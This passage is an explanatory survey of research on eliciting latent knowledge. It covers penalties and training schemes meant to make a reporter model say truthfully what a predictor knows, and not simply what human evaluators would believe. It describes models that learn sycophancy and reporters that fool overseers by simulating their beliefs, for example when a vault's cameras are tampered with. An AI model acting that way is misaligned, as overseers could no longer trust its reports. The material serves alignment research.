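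The second experiment tested sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. A user proposed an answer to a one-digit addition problem, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct classified it as correct or incorrect. The proposed answer was correct in half of the training examples. Rejecting a wrong answer earned 1 point, and approving it earned *s* points, where *s* measures how much the evaluator likes agreement. During training, *s* varied from 0.5 to 1.5, and the prompt showed it as a "suggestibility level" between 33% and 100%. The test prompts set the level to 0%.

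| Measure | No label | Shuffled labels | Correct labels | Before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed responses | 49.8% | 49.4% | 64.8% | 82.0% |
| Refusals | 3.8% | 3.5% | 0.5% | 8.7% |
| False approvals of sums | 47.9% | 47.6% | 21.6% | 47.4% |
| Accuracy on sums | 51.5% | 48.4% | 73.8% | 52.6% |

The correct labels clearly helped in both experiments, though less reliably in the second. Harris and colleagues trained the arithmetic model nine times with different random seeds. In six runs the model learned to respond strongly to the label, and in the other three it stayed as sycophantic as before. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the political experiment, so the scores may partly reflect a bias toward text in the style of a closely related model.

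Harris and colleagues discuss the older objection under another name. The model might use the label to identify which real evaluation process is behind an example, and then ignore a label that matches no real process. They are unsure, but they expect the model to take the label at face value at least to some extent, because any label that makes it more certain about some aspect of the evaluation is already a source of information.

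The experiments give them some support, since a label from outside the training range changed the models' behaviour in the intended direction. But neither experiment required much extrapolation. In the arithmetic task, approving a wrong answer earned less reward than rejecting it whenever *s* was below 1, which covers half of the training range. The model had therefore already trained with evaluators who rewarded honesty, and these had the lower numbers. Without labels, it learned only from the average reward, which was the same for approving a wrong answer as for rejecting it, so training put little pressure on it to change. In the political task, an unbiased evaluator falls between the two camps in the training data. The original model was also more even-handed than the trained one when given the same instruction, so the label partly restored an ability that training had damaged.

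A label for the SmartVault would have to describe someone who notices tampering that no human evaluator has ever noticed. No training example could show how this person's answers differ from those of someone who is only careful. The objection therefore still applies to the case ARC cares about, although the results make it less likely that models always dismiss a hypothetical evaluator. Researchers could test this case more closely by hiding a fact from every evaluator in training, making sure that the model knows it, and checking whether the model reports it when given a description of a better-informed evaluator.

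### Imitative generalization

If gradient descent finds knowledge that science lacks the resources to find, people might use gradient descent to improve their own beliefs. Christiano proposed a way to do this, called "learning the prior". Beth Barnes, who worked on it with him at OpenAI, described a simplified version in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (2021).

A prior is a judgement of how plausible each hypothesis is before seeing the data. In a neural network, gradient descent's preference for some functions over others plays a similar role. *Notes on Learning the Prior* traces imitative generalization to Christiano's view that this built-in prior is wrong because it doesn't capture what people believe. The proposal uses the human prior instead, and has the network go through a dataset too large for people to go through themselves.

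Barnes explains the idea with photos of dogs. In a labelled set *D*, every husky stands on snow, while in an unlabelled set *D*′, some huskies stand on grass. The people doing the labelling don't know the breeds. An ordinary network could learn to identify a husky by a lot of white in the lower half of the picture. This rule works perfectly on *D* but fails for the huskies on grass in *D*′.

Imitative generalization searches for a set of instructions *z* that people could follow. It chooses the *z* that maximizes

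log P(*z*) + ∑ log P(*y* | *x*, *z*),

where the sum covers every photo *x* in *D* with its label *y*. P(*z*) is how plausible people find the instructions, and P(*y* | *x*, *z*) is the probability they give to the correct label if they take the instructions as true. Maximizing this sum is the same as maximizing the prior plausibility times the likelihood.

Suppose *D* has 100 photos, and that either of two sets of instructions lets people give the correct label a probability of 0.9 each time. People think there is a 1 in 100 chance that "husky" means a fluffy, wolf-like dog, and a 1 in 100,000 chance that it means a picture with a white lower half. With natural logarithms, the scores are:

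| Instructions | Plausibility | Fit to 100 photos | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fluffy dog that looks like a wolf | −4.6 | −10.5 | −15.1 |
| A picture with a white lower half | −11.5 | −10.5 | −22.0 |

The sensible instructions win, even though the data can't tell the two apart. The full procedure has four steps:

1. People judge how plausible various instructions are and how likely each label is under them. Two models learn to imitate these judgements. In practice, people would compare pairs of options, because few could put an exact number on any of this.
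2. A search uses these models to find the best *z*. As it moves on to new candidates, people supply new judgements and the models learn from them.
3. People follow the winning *z* to label a sample of photos from *D*′.
4. A final model learns from these labels and handles the rest of *D*′.

The last model trains on a sample of the same photos that it will later classify, so it doesn't have to generalize from snow to grass. People do that generalizing when they apply the instructions. If *z* can represent any state of belief, the result is what a Bayesian would conclude after updating the human prior on all of *D*. This approximates how people would answer if they had studied every example themselves.

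The search scores *z* by how well *people* predict when they rely on it, so *z* has to contain whatever makes the predictions good. If an AI instead made a prediction and then explained it, the explanation could sound reasonable but have nothing to do with how the AI made the prediction.

Deciding what *z* should look like is much harder. Instructions in plain text would have to be extremely long to contain everything a vision model knows, and gradient descent can't search directly over text. Barnes suggests using debate or amplification to help people use a *z* too large to read. But text may be hopeless for some kinds of knowledge. For example, it is hard to imagine written instructions that would let a person predict how proteins fold.

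Alternatively, *z* could be a neural network with notes on what its parts do, such as "neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears". People could then leave some parts as black boxes. Barnes compares this to helping a blind person classify photos. If *z* were text, they would have to work through calculations on individual pixels, but with notes on the network they could just check whether the detectors for floppy ears and fluffy coats are active.

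The notes could be false, though. They would fit the training photos just as well if someone labeled the snow detector a husky detector. The human prior is supposed to rule this out, because a person can see that ears, tail and fur have no influence on the supposed husky detector. In ELK, a similar false note would be that a neuron tracks the diamond when it really tracks what a viewer will believe about the diamond.

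### When the best model has no diamond in it

Christiano and colleagues apply the method to the SmartVault by letting *z* be a change to the human Bayes net. They search for the change that lets people, with AI assistants, best predict the next part of the video. They consider this even more speculative than debate or amplification, but they again assume it works. An operator who adopts the new net knows as much as gradient descent could find within the budget, so they can label cases that would fool a reporter limited to human-understandable science.

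Ideally, *z* would add an account of transistors and leave "diamond" and "robber" unchanged. But the score rewards good predictions of the video, and the net that predicts best may have no nodes for diamonds or robbers. People may find a net with familiar concepts more plausible, but that advantage is fixed, while an advantage in prediction grows with the dataset. In the dog example, if the white-picture rule gave the correct labels a probability of 0.91 instead of 0.9, it would still lose on 100 photos, but on 1,000 it would win, scoring −105.8 against −110.0. In the same way, a strange but slightly more accurate model of the vault could win even if people found it less plausible.

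This is the counterexample that ARC calls ontology mismatch. The operator now has a net that predicts the video very well but can't be used to tell where the diamond is. The net might instead keep a node called "diamond" but change what that node stands for, which is at least as bad, and worse if nobody notices. Also rewarding *z* for answering questions about the diamond wouldn't help much, because people could supply answers only for cases they already understood, and a *z* that described how to work out what a viewer would believe would match all of those answers.

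In ARC's version of the Game of Life, people see only how many cells are alive in each 1,000-by-1,000 block. They explain these counts with objects, including one they call D, which has a size of 5 and moves diagonally. They put anything they can't make sense of into catch-all categories. The predictor knows the rules for individual cells. If people adopted those rules, they would predict the counts much better, but D isn't in those rules, because it is really a pattern of five live cells.

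Christiano and colleagues consider several ways an AI's concepts could differ from people's. People might think in terms of solid objects while the AI models atoms, or in terms of today's particle physics while the AI models vibrating strings. The researchers find these examples useful but unlikely. Such a mismatch would also be relatively easy to handle, because scientists are good at working out how a deeper theory produces familiar things. An AI might instead make long-term forecasts from alien principles about memes and society, without representing what any individual person wants.

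Christiano and colleagues worry most about models that are messy, whose concepts are neither higher-level nor lower-level than ours and might not even strike us as concepts. Researchers who look inside large language models find some computations they recognize and many they don't. Christiano and colleagues take seriously the possibility that these models mostly use human concepts and we haven't worked out how to read them, but they say that nobody knows enough to be confident, and that the models could become less comprehensible as they pass human ability.

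A builder could use imitative generalization only for narrow subjects such as transistors, and never train an incomprehensible model of the whole world. ARC ignores this possibility because it wants a method that still works if broad, incomprehensible models turn out to be the most useful.

### Recognizing the right translation

There is some hope, because people already have the new net and can examine how it makes its predictions, so they don't have to discover it by doing science. Christiano and colleagues compare this to aliens handing us the code of the simulation we live in, a computer to run it, and a program that turns the results into video. Working out the rules ourselves might have taken tens of thousands of years. With the code, we could watch ourselves walk around while the simulation runs and find out which parts of it are people and tables. Once we found the right correspondence,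 it might "click into place", perhaps after only a few years.

In the Game of Life, for example, someone who runs the cell rules would see the same five-cell pattern cross the grid every time people reported a D. If people could recognize the right translation this quickly, their judgement might provide a way to score reporters during training.

Christiano and colleagues want to describe how people would recognize the right correspondence for any net that the breaker provides, not just say that people might recognize it. They don't expect anyone to have time to carry out the procedure, but they want to be convinced that a team of people and AI assistants could do so with enough time. Without such a description, the builder still has a model that predicts very well and no way to tell an honest reading of it from a human simulator.

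The click might also be unreliable, because when a familiar concept is a very complicated function of the model's internals, a reporter has a lot of room to make up the structure that people are looking for. An interpretation that computes what people expect to see will fit those expectations at least as well as the true one. People would then need a way to judge whether the model already represented the diamond or the interpretation had added that structure. Christiano and colleagues think that such judgements amount to regularizers, which are penalties that depend on how a reporter gets its answers as well as on the answers themselves.

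They also hope to combine regularizers with imitative generalization. A penalty on computation, for example, might favor reporters that reuse what the predictor has already computed. The best-scoring reporter might then contain the direct translator alongside shortcuts that sometimes give false answers. If the builders knew the shortcuts in advance, they could search for a translator that scores well when combined with them, then remove the shortcuts before asking about the diamond.

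The builders usually won't know the shortcuts, so they could ask a person with AI assistants to score as well as possible in the regularized training task, and use imitative generalization to find whatever information helps that person most. This information would include the translator and any useful tricks. Later, the builders would ask the same person to ignore the score and use the information to answer truthfully.

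Christiano and colleagues estimate a less than 50% chance of improving the regularizers enough for this. The plan also requires imitative generalization to be at least as good as ordinary gradient descent at finding tricks that raise the score. The human prior should help, but the tricks must be in a form a person can use, and that may take more resources than training a network to apply them directly.

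## Penalizing the complexity of the reporter

The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers in training but arrive at them differently, which a regularizer can exploit. Christiano and colleagues write all of their regularizers in the same form:

total loss = question loss + λ × penalty

The question loss measures how bad people find the reporter's answers. The penalty's weight, λ, is 0.1 in their code. If the labels contain no errors, both reporters have the same question loss, so the one with the lower penalty has the lower total loss.

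A natural choice is to penalize the reporter's complexity. In the code, this penalty is the sum of the squares of the reporter's parameters. Other methods that keep networks simple, such as stopping training early, could serve the same purpose, and the same counterexample applies to nearly all of them. Complexity is easiest to think of as the number of bits needed to write the reporter down.

There is good reason to expect the direct translator to be simpler than the human simulator. The human simulator has to contain the entire human Bayes net, along with ways to do inference in it and to extract the footage from the latent state. The direct translator only needs to define each human concept in terms of the predictor's nodes. It doesn't need to model how thieves behave or how cameras work, because the predictor has already computed what happens.

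The builder can widen this gap by training a separate reporter for each kind of question, such as where the diamonds are, or even for a single question. The translator then needs only a few definitions, but the simulator still needs most of the human model, because what a viewer believes about the diamond depends on what they believe about thieves and cameras. Even one trustworthy answer would be useful, since the builder could then train a general reporter that has to agree with it.

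### Translation can cost more than simulation

The breaker responds by making the predictor bigger. The simulator's complexity depends only on the human Bayes net, so it stays the same. The translator has to connect the human net to the predictor's net, and its definitions can get longer as the two nets become more different.

Suppose the question is how many people are in the room. If the predictor represents the world as solid objects, the definition of a person may be fairly short. The definition is longer if the predictor represents molecules, and longer still if it represents atoms or fields. At some point the definition takes more bits than the whole human model, even if the reporter answers only this question.

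Christiano and colleagues admit that this example can't continue forever, since the physical world has finite complexity. But the breaker needs only one case where translation is more complex than simulation. They also think other mismatches between concepts could have the same effect, and that translation may already be quite complex for existing neural networks.

### The comparison in the Game of Life

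The Game of Life makes this comparison more exact. Christiano and colleagues give the people in it, who see only the cell count of each block, a short list of objects to explain the counts:

| Object | Live cells | Behaviour | How often an active region produces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | Stays still | 5% of steps |
| B | 3 | Moves back and forth | 3% of steps |
| C | 6–8 | Flickers | 1% of steps |
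| D | 5 | Moves diagonally | 2% of steps |
| E | 13 | Moves along a row or column | 0.1% of steps |

An "active" region is one that grows and shrinks in a way people can't explain. Object D is really a glider. The Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* (2022) describes how a glider's five cells in empty space produce the same pattern one square to the right and one square down after four steps.

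People ask how likely it is that a certain object is at a certain place and time. The direct translator looks up the object's cell pattern and adds up the probabilities the predictor assigns to histories that contain the pattern at that place and time. The human simulator turns each history into block counts, infers which objects a person would use to explain the counts, and answers based on those objects.

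*Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, an earlier draft of this example, describes a case where they disagree. People build thick walls out of patterns that never change. An adversary replaces part of a wall with constantly changing cells but keeps the total count the same. The counts look normal, so a reporter that reasons from them answers that the wall is intact.

Which reporter is more complex depends mainly on the size of the translator's list of cell patterns and of the simulator's model of how objects behave, because the other parts of both reporters are simple. The list's length is proportional to the number of cells in the patterns. Christiano and colleagues argue that the model of behaviour grows more slowly, since "moves diagonally" takes no longer to write for a large object than for a small one.

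They give no figures, but suppose there are five objects with *n* cells each. The translator needs 5*n* bits, and the simulator needs 2,000 + 100√*n*:

| Cells per object | Translator | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 500 bits | 3,000 bits |
| 900 | 4,500 bits | 5,000 bits |
| 10,000 | 50,000 bits | 12,000 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 5,000,000 bits | 102,000 bits |

The simulator becomes simpler than the translator at about 1,050 cells. If the reporter only has to answer questions about one of the five objects, the translator needs just *n* bits, while the simulator still needs the full model. The simulator still becomes simpler, but only at about 13,700 cells.

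The objects in the first table are far too small for this to happen. The large patterns also have to be hard to compress, because a million-cell pattern that repeats one small unit would have a short description.

A similar argument applies to running time. To find an object, the translator must check every cell in its pattern. Christiano and colleagues assume that people who deal with larger objects also observe the world more coarsely, so the work of explaining their observations grows more slowly than the number of cells. For large enough objects, the simulator is then faster as well as simpler. This argument depends on human inference staying easy, so penalizing running time is more promising than penalizing complexity.

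### Reporters that work with many predictors

The builder can also exploit the translator's dependence on the details of one predictor. Suppose the translator detects a diamond by checking whether the predictor's 38th and 187th nodes are equal. With a predictor whose nodes stood for something else, the translator's answers would be gibberish. The human simulator only has to find the footage, so it would give sensible answers with any predictor that represented the footage in the same way. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest penalizing a reporter by the logarithm of the number of predictors it works well with.

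The justification is that the reporter's parameters could do "double duty". If we already know how people think, a dictionary between the predictor's concepts and human ones also contains a lot of information about the predictor. The translator may be longer than the simulator, but it shortens the description of the predictor, so the predictor and translator together could take fewer bits to describe than the predictor and simulator.

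Nobody can count all possible predictors, so the pseudocode instead measures how hard it is to find a simpler predictor that fits the same reporter. For a predictor with parameters θ, it defines

L(θ) = inconsistency(θ, reporter) + ‖θ‖²

where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared parameters. To measure inconsistency, the predictor makes up some footage, a person asks a question about it, and the reporter answers from the latent state. The inconsistency is how bad the answer looks to someone who has seen the footage. Gradient descent then starts from the real predictor and searches for the alternative, θ_alt, with the lowest L. The penalty is

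L(θ_predictor) − L(θ_alt) + ‖θ_reporter‖²

The penalty is the reporter's own complexity plus any complexity the real predictor has beyond what the reporter needs. For example, suppose that the predictor takes 1,000,000 bits, the simulator 10,000 and the translator 50,000, and that both reporters are perfectly consistent with the predictor. Suppose also that the simulator needs a predictor of only 200,000 bits, while the translator needs one of at least 900,000. The simulator's penalty is then 800,000 + 10,000 = 810,000, and the translator's is 100,000 + 50,000 = 150,000.

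The consistency test should also cover conditional probabilities, such as how likely a block is to stay where it is, because a predictor that is certain nothing interesting will ever happen can easily be consistent with a reporter. The reporter might also lower its penalty by making the search for an alternative too hard. To prevent this, Christiano and colleagues would measure how much the reporter helps compress each step of the predictor's training, rather than only the finished predictor.

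The breaker's new reporter is a human simulator that stores a copy of the predictor. Before each answer, it compares a random part of the predictor with the copy and answers nonsensically if they differ. Any change to the predictor will therefore make some of the reporter's answers nonsensical, so the reporter works with only one predictor. These checks take very little computation, and a few of them can make the reporter even more sensitive to changes than the translator is.

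This reporter does have to store the predictor, which would take 1,000,000 bits in the example above and make the translator much simpler by comparison. But suppose the predictor takes only 20,000 bits to describe and still needs a 50,000-bit translator. The spot-checking simulator then takes 10,000 + 20,000 = 30,000 bits, while the translator takes at least 50,000. An ordinary simulator wouldn't do any worse, because the complexity it is penalized for can't exceed the predictor's. For the same reason, double duty can't save more than 20,000 bits.

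The Game of Life shows how a predictor could be this simple and still be hard to translate. Its rules take a few lines, but they apply to every cell of an enormous grid, and the objects people care about may be huge patterns of cells. A predictor that applied the same few laws to every atom would be similar.

Two entrants in the 2022 contest tried to strengthen the penalty by also applying it to reporters that are easy to *adapt* to many predictors. The Alignment Research Center replied that training could produce a simulator so obfuscated that adapting it would be as hard as starting again.

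### When the predictor already models people

A predictor needs information about what the world is like to begin with, as well as the laws of physics. This includes the fact that rooms often contain people, and how those people think. This might make every good predictor too complex for the breaker's counterexample to work.

Christiano and colleagues doubt that the translator's usefulness for compressing the predictor would outweigh its extra complexity. The simulator and the translator both fully determine how people answer questions, so they are equally useful for compressing the part of the predictor that models people. The translator would have to make up for its extra complexity by compressing the rest of the predictor, which may be too simple to compress much. They don't consider the question completely settled.

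If the predictor already models people, a reporter that simulates a human may also be simpler, because it can share the predictor's weights and reuse that model instead of building its own. Christiano and colleagues think this reuse is almost inevitable if the reporter and predictor are trained together. They still focus on reporters that model people from scratch, because a method that only prevented sharing would not rule these out.

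Sharing could help the translator too, because a predictor that models people should contain a lot of information about what their words mean. In *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021), Evan Hubinger considers it quite plausible that the translator could reuse enough of this information to cancel the simulator's advantage, but he gives two ways this could fail. The predictor might model people as networks of neurons, which would make the meanings hard to extract. Or it might model how people reason in words, including their mistakes, and the easiest way for the translator to reuse that model would be to copy the mistakes.

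### The two-head strategy

Christiano had already proposed a way to remove the simulator's advantage in *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021). The model has two heads that share one model of the world. One head translates honestly, and the other looks up what a person would say. The proposal fills in the model's parameters in two stages:

1. Choose both heads and part of the world model, leaving out how people answer questions.
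2. Fill in the rest of the world model, including the people, and keep only versions in which the two heads agree on the training questions.

In Christiano's example, the world model takes *N* bits, where *N* is a trillion. The honest head takes 10,000 bits and the simulating head 1,000, so an ordinary preference for simplicity would choose the simulator. With two stages, the first costs *N*/2 + 11,000 bits. The second would normally cost *N*/2, but few ways of filling in the people make them speak in a way that matches the honest head. If the chance of this is 2^−10,000, knowing that the heads agree saves 10,000 bits:

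| Model | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator alone | *N* + 1,000 | *N* + 1,000 |
| Translator alone | *N* + 10,000 | *N* + 10,000 |
| Two heads | (*N*/2 + 11,000) + (*N*/2 − 10,000) | *N* + 1,000 |

An ordinary model needs a full description of people and then a second description of their language for the translator. Here, the description of the language also supplies part of the description of people, and this saving offsets the complexity that the honest head adds.

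Adam Scherlis explains the mathematics in *Understanding the two-head strategy for teaching ML* (2022). Let *a* be what the first stage chooses, *b* what the second fills in, and *G* the test that *b* must pass. The procedure picks *a* once and then tries one *b* after another until *G* holds. This changes the probability of a passing pair from *p*(*a*, *b*) to

*p*(*a*, *b*) / *p*(*G* | *a*)

A choice of *a* therefore gains if few values of *b* would pass its test. A comment on the explanation compares this to doors. Almost anything can open a door that only needs a push, but only one key opens a complicated lock, so you can infer much more about what opened the lock. Two simulating heads would be like the door that only needs a push, because they agree no matter which people the second stage fills in, and so they save nothing.

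Nested searches like this would be very slow, so Christiano hopes to approximate them by alternating between small updates to the two sets of parameters. Even if this works, the result is only a tie. The two heads could always agree by becoming copies of each other, so agreement can't save more bits than were needed to specify the honest head.

To break the tie, Christiano suggests labelling the data with both a simple process, in which a person just answers the questions, and a complex one, in which people also consult camera footage, other witnesses and AI assistants. The two heads have to agree on a small dataset where the simple process gives the right answers. The first head also has to match a larger dataset, which includes some mistakes from the simple process that the complex process corrected.

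A head that simulates the simple process will now get some labels wrong. If simulating the complex process takes 2,000 bits, a model built around it needs about *N* + 2,000 bits, while the honest head paired with a simple simulator still needs *N* + 1,000. Christiano calls the assumptions behind this "somewhat-heroic". One is that the complex process is harder to simulate than the simple one, which he thinks is most likely if the complex process uses AI systems as large as the one in training.

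### Cheaper ways to save bits

Hubinger worked with Christiano on the proposal and analysed it as a contest between an attacker and a defender. The main weakness is that the first stage can impose any test, not just agreement between the heads, using only the bits needed to write the test down. A dishonest model can use this to save bits too.

For example, a dishonest model could leave its whole world model to the second stage and require it to be logically consistent. Few world models would pass this test, so it might save many bits. An honest model can add the same test, but the savings may overlap. If consistency already determines part of how people use language, agreement between the heads will save less than 10,000 bits. In Christiano's example, the honest model has an advantage of only 1,000 bits, which it would lose if the overlap were larger than that.

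A worse attack requires the world model to predict one part of each training input from the rest. This requirement could determine most of the world model, including how people speak, so that agreement between the heads would save almost nothing. The defender can reduce this problem by testing agreement on all possible inputs instead of the training data. But people would answer many of those inputs wrongly, so the test has to skip any question that the people in the model couldn't understand.

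This creates a problem that Hubinger calls "humans with rocks for brains". If the second stage fills in people who understand nothing, the test skips every question, so they pass automatically. Passing is then no longer rare, so requiring it saves almost nothing. Hubinger considers this basically fatal to the revised version, though a test limited to basic facts might avoid the problem if someone can define those facts without using the model of people.

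Christiano's *Answering questions honestly given world-model mismatches* (2021) describes another problem, which arises when the predictor's concepts don't match human ones. The honest model must then include a correspondence, *c*, between the predictor's states and the states in the human world model. The dishonest model needs the human world model but not *c*, and it can save bits by requiring the human world model to roughly match the predictor's predictions in training.

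To justify its complexity, *c* would have to be a good way of guessing how people see the world. But people may have formed their world model by searching for a simple one that predicts well. If so, running the same kind of search is already close to the best way of guessing their model, and going through *c* may be much worse. Christiano isn't very confident in this argument and thinks *c* might be simple enough.

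### Using consistency to compress the reporter

Christiano and colleagues later generalized the two-head strategy to compress the reporter itself. The reporter specifies only part of its translation, and a search fills in the rest to make the answers consistent with what people believe.

Suppose the predictor models the world in terms of quarks. A full definition of a diamond in those terms might be enormous, but the reporter could instead contain a short description: diamonds are rare, hard and sparkly and come from the Earth's mantle. It would then search for an arrangement of quarks that fits. If a few facts are enough to pick out diamonds, this reporter could be simpler than the human simulator, which has to contain everything people know about them. In the Game of Life, the reporter could replace a million-cell pattern with a description such as "moves diagonally, and active regions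 produce it on 2% of steps".

This approach is most promising where the penalty on reporters that fit many predictors fails. When the predictor is simple, the reporter can't do much to compress it, but the predictor and a few facts may be enough to reconstruct a long translation. Christiano and colleagues think combining the two methods could plausibly make the predictor and translator together simpler than the predictor and simulator together.

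However, a human simulator can satisfy the same facts. A function that reports a diamond whenever a viewer would believe there is one will also describe diamonds as rare, hard and sparkly. The reporter therefore has to specify, in few bits, a family of functions that includes the translator but excludes the simulator. Training could search for such a family, so nobody would have to design it by hand, but Christiano and colleagues don't know whether one exists.

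## Penalizing the reporter's computation time

Even if the human simulator can be simpler than the direct translator, the builder might still be able to make training favor the translator by penalizing computation time. In the pseudocode from Christiano and colleagues, the penalty is the time the reporter takes to answer a question. In practice, they would calculate this time from the network's architecture and the input, so that gradient descent can reduce it. For training to make the reporter faster, the reporter's parameters have to control how long it runs. The builder could also limit how much computation the reporter may do.

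The builder can again focus on a single question. The simulator has to do inference in the whole human Bayes net to work out whether a viewer would believe the diamond is in the room, while the translator only has to look up what the predictor has inferred about the diamond.

### Reusing the predictor's inference

It is easy to go from causes to effects in a Bayes net by starting at the top and sampling each node given its causes. Working back from the footage to its causes can be much harder, because many histories could have produced the same footage. The most obvious method is to calculate the probability of every possible state of the net. A net with 30 yes-or-no nodes has about a billion states, and each extra node doubles that number. Approximate methods are faster but make mistakes.

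The predictor has already done this work in its own net, and its latent state contains the result. The translator can use that result, while the simulator has to do inference again in the human net. The penalty counts only the reporter's own computation, so the predictor's inference doesn't add to the translator's penalty.

The breaker can respond as with the complexity penalty, by making the predictor bigger. If the predictor has 10¹³ nodes, answering almost any question may mean looking at a huge number of them, which takes a long time even if each one is quick to check. As the predictor grows, a simulator whose running time stayed the same would eventually be faster.

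But the simulator's running time might increase. The simulator that survived the test with the human operator does the best inference it can, and it has to answer correctly wherever the translator does. A bigger predictor may detect subtler events, and the simulator then needs more computation to detect them too. Christiano and colleagues therefore think the translator's advantage could grow with the predictor.

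To see how much depends on this, suppose that the translator checks one in every 1,000 of the predictor's nodes. Suppose also that the simulator needs a billion steps for an easy question, and one step for every ten of the predictor's nodes for a hard one:

| Predictor's nodes | Translator's steps | Simulator's steps, easy questions | Simulator's steps, hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁰ | 10⁷ | 10⁹ | 10⁹ |
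| 10¹² | 10⁹ | 10⁹ | 10¹¹ |
| 10¹³ | 10¹⁰ | 10⁹ | 10¹² |
| 10¹⁵ | 10¹² | 10⁹ | 10¹⁴ |

The simulator is faster on easy questions once the predictor has more than 10¹² nodes, but the translator is always 100 times as fast on hard questions.

The theorems of Friedl and colleagues don't account for this difference. They assume that every agent makes the best possible use of its model of the world, so they don't count the computation their evaluation simulator uses for inference.

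### Why the questions have to be hard

The breaker's counterexample is a dataset of easy questions. If people's Bayes net allowed exact inference, the simulator would take a fixed amount of time, however large the predictor became. The Game of Life example with very large objects works similarly.

Exact inference isn't realistic, as the example of the operator's encrypted text showed. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, far too many for any reporter to try.

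Adding encrypted messages to the dataset doesn't help, though. A predictor that sees only the encrypted text can't decrypt it either, and the translator can report only what the predictor has inferred. Both reporters get questions about the messages wrong, so these examples don't favour either one.

A useful question would be one that the predictor can answer only with a lot of computation. Suppose the key has just 40 bits, or about 1.1 trillion possibilities. A very large predictor might search through them if the message affected the footage it had to forecast. The translator could then look up the message, while the simulator would have to repeat the search. But the footage might also reveal the message, for example by showing a thief opening the box that the message named, and then the simulator wouldn't need the key.

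For the penalty to select the translator, the dataset would have to meet three conditions:

1. Some questions are so hard that the simulator answers them slowly or wrongly.
2. The translator answers these questions correctly, because the predictor has already solved the underlying problem.
3. No other change to the simulator would save more time than translating.

The third condition may be the hardest to meet. In the example where an operator hacks the camera through one of a hundred known vulnerabilities, a modified simulator could look up which one the predictor detected instead of searching for it, then do the rest of its reasoning in the human net. It might be faster than the full translator on every training question. But if the vault later used the transistor attack, which has no node in the human net, this reporter would still answer that the diamond was safe.

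Christiano and colleagues still say that this counterexample leaves much more hope than the earlier ones. The breaker can defeat the complexity penalty just by choosing a predictor that is hard enough to translate, but here the training questions must also be easy, and the builder has some control over those. They couldn't rule out a clever dataset that gives the translator a large enough advantage, and left the search for one to further research.

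Christiano and colleagues would also accept a reporter that isn't fully honest. Even if honesty is unlikely to be *exactly* the fastest policy, the best-scoring reporter might use the direct translator to save time, along with some misleading shortcuts. They think this would deal with the hardest part of ELK, which is finding any task that direct translation helps to solve. The builder could then try to extract the translator with imitative generalization.

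This still assumes that translation takes a practical amount of computation. If there were no limit, an honest vault might need far too much, however good the dataset. Christiano has expressed some hope that there is a limit. A predictor counts as knowing about a theft only if it uses that information to make better forecasts, so reading the information out may not require much more than the predictor's own computation, plus an amount that depends on the human model. Such a limit would help with competitiveness, but it wouldn't defeat the counterexample, because a translator that uses little computation compared with an enormous predictor can still be slower than a simulator that works only in the human net.

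### Where hard questions might come from

Christiano and colleagues have no general method for coming up with hard questions. If they had to train a reporter on short notice, they would ask highly skilled people to invent situations that are as demanding as possible for a bad reporter but easy for one that knows what really happened.

Christiano had considered a more systematic source of extra computation for the simulator in *Answering questions honestly given world-model mismatches*. AI helpers as capable as the system in training could set up extra sensors and investigate on people's behalf. A simulator would then have to work out what people would conclude from everything the helpers observed. If the helpers' methods are ingenious enough, this could take more computation than honest translation.

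He gives several reasons to doubt that this would keep working as AI systems improve:

- People would have to understand what the helpers' readings mean. If a helper builds sensors out of tiny machines that nobody understands, people need honest answers about how the readings relate to the world, which is a problem much like the original one.
- Better helpers might not make the observations more complex in any important way. Even a very capable AI might be limited to building smaller and smaller cameras, and a simulator could then just assume some upper limit on what people can see.
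- A simulator might not need to follow the helpers' work in detail. It could treat the helpers as being about as capable as itself and work out the likely outcome of a contest between those who build sensors and those who tamper with them.

Christiano guesses that the approach either succeeds completely, because attackers can't fool the sensors, or gives honesty only a modest, fixed advantage. A fixed advantage isn't enough, because the breaker can always choose a larger predictor. He also finds it odd to need new physical sensors to extract information the model already has.

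### Combining speed with simplicity

In *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022), Evan Hubinger replies directly to ARC's proposal. A speed prior is a preference for models that compute their answers quickly. Hubinger considers ARC's argument fragile because it depends on strong assumptions about how hard the training questions are, but he mainly objects to what happens when speed is the only criterion.

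The fastest way to fit the training data may be to store every question with its answer, but a reporter that does this will be useless on new questions. To prevent this, the builder has to penalize complexity as well. But the translator may be much more complex than the simulator, so this penalty may favor the simulator. Hubinger has found many extra penalties that help the translator, but they all work only alongside a preference for simplicity. He thinks none of them is a full solution if translation can be arbitrarily complex.

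The balance between the two penalties therefore matters a great deal. Let *w* be the number of steps of computation that count as much as one bit of complexity. The total penalty is then

steps + *w* × bits

Here are four made-up reporters that answer all the training questions correctly:

| Reporter | Bits | Steps per question |
|---|---|---|
| Human simulator | 10,000 | 1,000,000,000 |
| Direct translator | 50,000 | 10,000,000 |
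| Simulator with stored results | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Table of all training answers | 1,000,000,000 | 30 |

The translator has the lowest penalty when *w* is between about 9.5 and 24,750. The ordinary simulator has the lowest penalty above this range. The simulator that saves time by storing some of its inferences in advance has the lowest penalty below it, unless *w* is less than about 0.001, in which case the table does.

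This is a wide range, so a mixture of the two penalties might work. But if the translator needs 2,000,000 bits instead of 50,000, the simulator with stored results is both simpler and faster, and no value of *w* gives the translator the lower total penalty. The builder would then have to find harder questions, on which stored results save less time. Hubinger's objection therefore succeeds as long as the breaker can make translation more complex without making simulation much slower. It doesn't show that this would happen with a real predictor.

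Even where a good balance exists, the builder has to find it without knowing which reporter is honest. Hubinger suggests measuring speed by circuit size, the number of logic gates needed to compute the answer. The builder then has no balance to set, because a list of the gates also describes the circuit, so a preference for small circuits already includes some preference for simplicity. Hubinger knows of no particular reason why circuit size would favour the translator, and no strong reason why it wouldn't.

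Circuit *depth*, the number of gates a signal passes through in sequence, would be a riskier measure. A commenter on *Musings on the Speed Prior* points out that a lookup table's depth grows with the logarithm of its number of entries. But a table with a billion entries needs a depth of only about 30, so penalizing depth would do little to discourage large tables. The commenter proposes also penalizing the length of the wires. In three-dimensional space, the time to reach an entry then grows at least as fast as the cube root of the table's size, which is 1,000 for a billion entries.

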